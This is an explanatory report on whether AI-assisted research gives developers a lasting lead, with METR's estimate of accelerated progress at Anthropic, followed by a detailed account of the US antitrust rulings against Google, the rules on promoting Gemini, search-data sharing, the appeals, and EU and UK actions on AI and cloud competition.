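The best evidence that this has started comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence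 interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Without that help, Anthropic would have been improving at

1 + 0.20 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times its earlier pace. In the spring, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Anthropic's progress. METR is confident that it does not, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong.

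The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published report, so outsiders cannot check it.

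Even if METR is right, its findings do not show that owning compute secures a lasting lead. Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, according to Epoch AI. A developer evidently needs access to many chips and a good model to use for research, but it can rent the chips.

Owning chips could matter more if AI systems became much more productive at research. Google might then gain more from using a TPU to run those systems than from renting it to Anthropic. Google could keep more of its new chips, apart from those it has already promised to customers.

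Researchers also disagree about how far AI can improve without more compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute drives the discovery of better methods. The model assumes that software alone can't produce runaway progress, which the paper's data can't prove. Under that assumption, a developer that could not expand its compute would slow down. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning sped up progress in 2024 and 2025 without compute growing any faster. If the post is right, chips matter less than good ideas, which are easier for rivals to copy.

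The methods behind the recent acceleration in AI progress have already spread between developers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress across the industry has sped up on three of four measures. A separate trend for reasoning models, which have improved two to three times as fast as other models, fits the data best. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within about a month.

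Whether faster research widens the leader's advantage depends on how quickly rivals can copy the leader's advances. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year on the Capabilities Index, so a rival four months behind trails by about 4.7 points. If everyone progresses twice as fast but copying still takes four months, the gap grows to 9.3 points. If copying also takes half as long, the gap stays at 4.7. The leader pulls further ahead every year only if it keeps progressing faster than everyone else.

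Work inside a company can also limit the speed-up. Suppose AI makes 80% of the research process ten times faster, while the other 20%, such as waiting for training runs and deciding which projects get chips, takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes

1 / (0.20 + 0.80/10) ≈ 3.6

times faster, and can never become more than five times faster until the company also speeds up the remaining 20%. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck suggests that Anthropic had not reached such a limit by October 2026, but it might at a higher speed.

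Anthropic evidently thinks its advantage could leak to rivals. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If a few pages of text could help a rival, so could an employee who changes jobs. Secrecy can delay the spread of Anthropic's methods, but a rival that learns them could rent the chips needed to use them.

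## What have courts and regulators done about it?

American courts have found that Google illegally monopolised web search and parts of the advertising-technology business. Neither ruling found a monopoly in AI models or compute. The search judgment limits how Google can get Gemini onto other companies' phones and browsers, but Google can still put Gemini in its own products. No American court has told Google how to divide its TPUs between Gemini and its rivals.

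### What did the search case decide?

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which allows a company to have a monopoly but not to protect it by shutting out competitors. Google had illegally protected its monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* puts Google's share of American search queries at about 90% for many years.

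Google broke the law through its contracts with phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers. It paid them more than $26 billion in 2021 to make it the default search engine, and paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022. The contracts were exclusive, so rivals got few queries. Search companies use queries to learn which pages people want, so the rivals' results stayed worse, and Google's partners had even less reason to switch.

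The plaintiffs asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and perhaps Android later, and to ban nearly all payments for search placement. Google offered only to give up exclusive contracts for three years. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on 2 September, Mehta ordered Google to share some search data and sell its search results to competitors, under a judgment lasting six years. He refused to ban the payments or order the sale of Chrome or Android. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) describes this as choosing rules about Google's behaviour over changes to its structure.

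Under American law, plaintiffs seeking a structural remedy must present stronger evidence, showing a clear link between the illegal conduct and the company's market power. Judge Mehta found that Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restrictions, so forcing Google to sell them would not fit the violation.

### Why did a search case cover Gemini?

At the liability trial, no witness described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. At the remedies hearing in 2025, the first witness spoke mostly about generative AI. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were using chatbots.

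Google objected that chatbots were not part of the markets it had monopolised. Mehta relied on the 2002 Microsoft case, in which a court extended a remedy to server software because it could threaten Windows in much the same way as the products Microsoft had illegally suppressed. He reasoned that chatbots, like search engines, answer a broad range of questions, so they could weaken Google's hold on search, and that Google could use its old contract terms to keep them off phones.

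Generative AI also made Mehta more lenient. He thought Google's new competitors could afford to bid for default positions, which almost no search company had been able to afford for decades. He refused to stop Google from favouring Gemini in its own products, partly because Meta, Microsoft and xAI promote their chatbots that way.

Mehta described the AI business as highly competitive and found that Google's models had no distinct advantage. Usage data supported this. Google estimated that on 28 March 2025 its Gemini app received 140 million queries, against 1.2 billion for ChatGPT and more than 200 million for Meta AI. Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity together received 155 million, which left Gemini with about 8% of the total. By June 2026 Comscore put Gemini at 30% of American prompts. The two figures cover different places and products, but Gemini has clearly become a much stronger competitor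 than it was when Mehta was asked to restrain it. His finding that the market is competitive has held up better, since Claude also grew quickly.

### How can Google still promote Gemini?

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the exact rules in its *Final Judgment* of 5 December 2025. They apply to devices sold in the United States, except those that run Google's ChromeOS.

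| Subject | Google may | Google may not |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Pay a phone maker or browser developer to carry Gemini or make it the default | Sign such a deal for more than a year |
| Several devices | Pay for Gemini on one device | Make that payment depend on what the partner puts on another device |
| Several products | Pay for Search and for Gemini separately | Pay for one only if the partner also takes the other |
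| App licences | License its Play Store, Maps or YouTube | Withhold a licence because a phone does not carry Gemini |
| Rival chatbots | Compete with them for a place on the phone | Pay a partner to leave them out |

Suppose Google would pay a phone maker $5 per phone to carry Search and $2 to carry Gemini. If Google could offer $7 for both and nothing for either alone, the developer of a rival chatbot would have to pay more than $7 per phone to replace Gemini. With separate payments, the developer only has to pay more than $2.

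Google wanted looser rules for Gemini than for Search. It argued that it had no market power in chatbots and should be allowed to require partners that licensed Maps or YouTube to take Gemini too. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the judgment, says Mehta refused because he did not want Google to repeat with AI what it had done in search. He also rejected longer contracts that partners could leave once a year, after the plaintiffs warned that Google would find ways to make leaving expensive.

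The rules for Apple cover Siri as well as Safari, and any agreement to pay for a default must come up for renewal after a year. It is less clear how the rules apply to Apple's multi-year agreement to use Gemini, in which Apple pays Google for technology to build Apple's own models, rather than Google paying Apple for a place on the iPhone.

The judgment barely restricts the route through which Gemini reaches the most people. Google can still show Gemini's answers in Search and build the assistant into Chrome, because Mehta refused to ban it from favouring its own products. The plaintiffs had never claimed that such favouritism was illegal, and he said he could not forbid it just because Google might misuse it later.

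### Who can get Google's search data?

Chatbots often look up current web pages before answering, which is called grounding. To do this well, they need a large, up-to-date index of the web. Witnesses described an "80–20 problem" in which a newcomer can build an index that handles 80% of queries fairly soon, but the remaining, unusual queries are much harder to handle. OpenAI asked Google for a grounding partnership and Google declined, though it supplied Meta with search results for the same purpose. The public record on TPUs contains no equally clear example of Google refusing an AI rival something it wanted.

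Under the judgment, a qualified competitor can buy several kinds of help:

- a list of the pages in Google's index, with details such as when Google last visited each page and how likely it is to be spam
- data about users' searches and clicks that Google uses in two of its ranking systems
- finished search results and text advertisements, under five-year licences

Google must supply the first two at marginal cost, but it does not have to reveal its algorithms or its trained language models. A competitor can use Google's search results for at most 40% of its American queries in the first year, and the limit then falls. A chatbot with 10 billion American queries a year could get Google's results for 4 billion of them in that first year while it improved its own index.

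Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, warned that rivals would depend on Google's work and that Google would have less reason to improve a product it had to share. In response, Mehta narrowed the data Google had to share, but he expected competition in AI to keep Google investing. The falling limit should also push rivals to build their own systems.

Mehta changed the definition of a competitor to include AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. They must meet security standards, show a plan to compete in or with search, and qualify again every year. They also must not pose a risk to American national security, a condition that could exclude a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek.

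The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. In May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that Google had not yet had to share any data, because the five-member committee overseeing the technical work had not settled the licence terms, the privacy rules or the test for who qualifies. By October the two sides were disputing the details. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the government wanted measures beyond what Mehta had ordered. He had allowed about a year for the preparations, which is a long time in AI, where the highest-scoring model has changed about every seven weeks.

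### What are the two sides arguing on appeal?

Google appealed in January 2026. It is challenging both the finding that it broke the law and the remedies, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. In its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026), filed in May, Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it was the best and earned them the most. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes the company as saying it won "fair and square". Google repeated in October that competition on the merits is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

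In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accepts that quality matters but replies that the contracts were exclusive and kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve. Google's search engine can be the best and still owe part of its lead to those contracts. The department also defends the data sharing and the decision to cover AI products.

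In its cross-appeal, the government asks for the payment ban that Mehta refused. It argues that he should have decided whether the ban was necessary to restore competition before considering the harm to others. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants to end the sharing of search-advertising revenue with Apple and other partners. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports the states' added argument that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

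Mehta had accepted that a ban on Google's payments might open the market. The government's economist predicted that rivals could gain 31% of queries, but Mehta found that estimate too speculative. He worried more about the companies Google pays. Mozilla said that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business, and Samsung said it might have to raise prices. Mehta also cited research by Allcott and colleagues, whose model showed many users ending up with a search engine they liked less.

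A ban could also leave Google richer, at least at first. If its partners kept it as the default without being paid, Google would save the $26 billion. At the price Anthropic paid, that would buy about a million Ironwood TPUs, equal to nearly half the computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. But Google is short of chips rather than money, so it could not spend the savings that way quickly.

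The government's best argument is Mehta's concession that the payments could keep the search market frozen. He said he might reconsider them if competition did not recover. A win for the government would probably affect Google's search deals first. If Google gets the liability finding overturned, the limits on its Gemini deals will end too, because they depend on the search violation.

The Justice Department and Google asked the appeals court to hear argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. As of the government's 21 October brief, the court had not scheduled argument.

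### Why did the advertising case not lead to a breakup?

In a separate case in Virginia, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two kinds of technology for selling advertisements on websites. In September 2026, she ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but rejected the government's request for a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The government has not ruled out an appeal, and Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* mentions an appeal by Google.

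In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed two critics of these outcomes. Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, said both judges lacked courage. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University put more of the blame on the government for not bringing in enough engineers to challenge Google's claim that its systems were nearly impossible to separate. Kshirsagar's point matters more for AI, because anyone who wanted to separate Gemini from Google's data centres would hear the same claim and would need people who could test it.

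### Have regulators challenged Google's stake in Anthropic?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff study in January 2025 of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity, some rights to revenue, and certain consultation and control rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

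FTC staff thought partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could leave other developers short of compute and engineers, make it harder for the AI partner to change suppliers, and give cloud companies confidential information about a competitor. The staff's study did not conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal. The concern about changing suppliers looks too strong for OpenAI, which has since added suppliers, but Anthropic now has minimum payments to Google that run to 2033.

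Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether Google's partnership with Anthropic amounted to a merger. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, so it had no power to investigate further. Most of the money now involved came later, including Google's $10 billion purchase of non-voting shares and Anthropic's $121.3 billion spending commitment. The CMA can consider commercial ties as well as voting rights when assessing influence, so a new review would have much more to examine.

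The plaintiffs in the US search case wanted 30 days' notice before Google bought any interest in a company with a competing AI product. This requirement would have covered the $10 billion deal, but Mehta rejected it because Google's violation had nothing to do with acquisitions. Companies already have to report large purchases of voting shares, above $126.4 million in 2025, but purchases of non-voting shares are generally exempt.

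### What have the EU and the UK done about Gemini, Android and cloud services?

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, so the European Commission can act without first proving a violation. The law already covers Google Search, Android and Chrome. In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify Google's duties. One concerns giving rival AI assistants the same access to Android features that Gemini has, and the other concerns sharing search data, including whether chatbot providers can receive it. The Commission set itself six months to finish both. Such proceedings lead to binding instructions instead of fines.

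In December 2025 the Commission also began investigating whether Google uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI on unfair terms, while stopping rival developers from training on the videos. If so, Google has a data advantage that competitors could not get by renting more compute.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows the regulator to impose rules on the company. The decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but leaves out the Gemini app, which the CMA said it would keep under review. Later that month, the CMA gave Google's and Apple's mobile platforms the same status. Its first proposals for search, published in January 2026, included letting publishers keep their articles out of AI Overviews.

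In cloud services, the CMA and the European Commission have both concentrated on Amazon and Microsoft. A CMA inquiry that ended in July 2025 found that each company had 30% to 40% of British cloud spending, and recommended considering strategic market status for those two but not for Google. The Commission opened cloud investigations into the same two companies in November 2025. But total cloud spending is a poor guide to AI, because Google owns more AI compute than either company.

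### Which remedies fit which problem?

Both court cases dealt with conduct that began long before Gemini existed. In *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, Wheeler and Baer (2025) see a need for forward-looking policy. The table matches the main proposals to the problems they would address.

| Remedy | Problem | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on defaults | Google uses its older monopolies to win users for Gemini | In force in the US since February 2026, under appeal |
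| Equal access to compute | Google favours Gemini over rivals that use TPUs | No general duty in the US; possible in narrow cases in the EU |
| Cloud portability | Customers find it expensive to leave | Already law in the EU |
| Separating cloud from models | Google gains when a customer's model fails | Would need a new law or a proven violation |
| Partnership review | An investor gains influence or secrets | Possible under merger law, with gaps |
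| Public compute | Newcomers cannot afford enough accelerators | Governments can do it if they fund it |

The argument for limits on defaults is that chatbots should compete for users without having to outbid a search monopoly. These limits work best against Google's contracts with other companies and do little about its own products. Stricter limits could also backfire, because Gemini is still the challenger to ChatGPT and many people may like having it in Search. Judge Mehta noted that European rules requiring phones to offer a choice of search engine had done little for competition.

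A duty to give rivals access to computing power on the same terms as Gemini would directly address the risk that Google delays or overcharges a competitor during a shortage. The main objection is that the duty could reduce the supply of computing power. Suppose Google would spend $100 on a data centre, needs $120 back to make the project worthwhile, and expects $125, of which $10 comes from being able to serve Gemini first. With the duty, Google would expect only $115 and would not build, so its rivals would have equal access to fewer chips.

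A regulator would also have to decide what equal treatment means when there are not enough TPUs for everyone. American courts are reluctant to order a company to deal with its rivals if they cannot supervise the terms. Under European law, a rival usually has to show that it could not manage without the input, which would be hard for Anthropic because it runs Claude on several kinds of chip. In a 2025 case about Android Auto, the EU's highest court relaxed that test for platforms that a company has opened to outsiders, but it is unclear whether the court would treat Google's TPU cloud the same way. Requiring Google to publish prices and waiting times would be a milder measure, and would at least make unequal treatment visible.

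The EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers switch since September 2025, and it bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. These rules should help smaller customers, for whom the charges can be an obstacle, but they matter much less to frontier developers. At an assumed fee of 5 cents per gigabyte, moving 10 million gigabytes would cost $500,000, and Anthropic's minimum payments to Google reach that amount about every 16 minutes. Long contracts and software tuned for one chip are bigger barriers. Weakening the contracts would make it easier for customers to switch, but suppliers use them to justify building data centres.

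**Separating cloud from models.** If different companies owned Google Cloud and Gemini, the cloud company would gain nothing by hurting Claude. Separation would remove that incentive more completely than any fair-treatment rule could. But the two companies would find it harder to design chips and models together, which could make Gemini more expensive to run. Google Cloud could also still charge high prices during a shortage. Two judges have refused to break up businesses in which they had found illegal monopolies, so a court is unlikely to order a separation in a market where nobody has proved an illegal monopoly.

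Reviewing a merger or partnership early is easier than undoing it after a developer has built its models around one supplier. Regulators can also target the worst terms, such as exclusivity or access to confidential plans, and leave the investment alone. But investors may hesitate if a regulator can reopen their deals. Anthropic used money from Google and Amazon to become one of Gemini's strongest competitors, so a strict policy in 2023 might have left the market with one fewer frontier developer.

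**Public compute.** Governments could buy accelerators and rent them to newcomers on equal terms, since they have no competing model of their own to favour. Existing projects are far too small. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s, or about 0.1% of what Google owned at the end of 2025. Matching the compute OpenAI was using then would cost about $19 billion for the chips alone, at the price Anthropic paid for Ironwood. The government would also have to compete with other buyers for scarce memory and packaging. A smaller public system can still help university researchers, and regulators who want to test companies' claims themselves.
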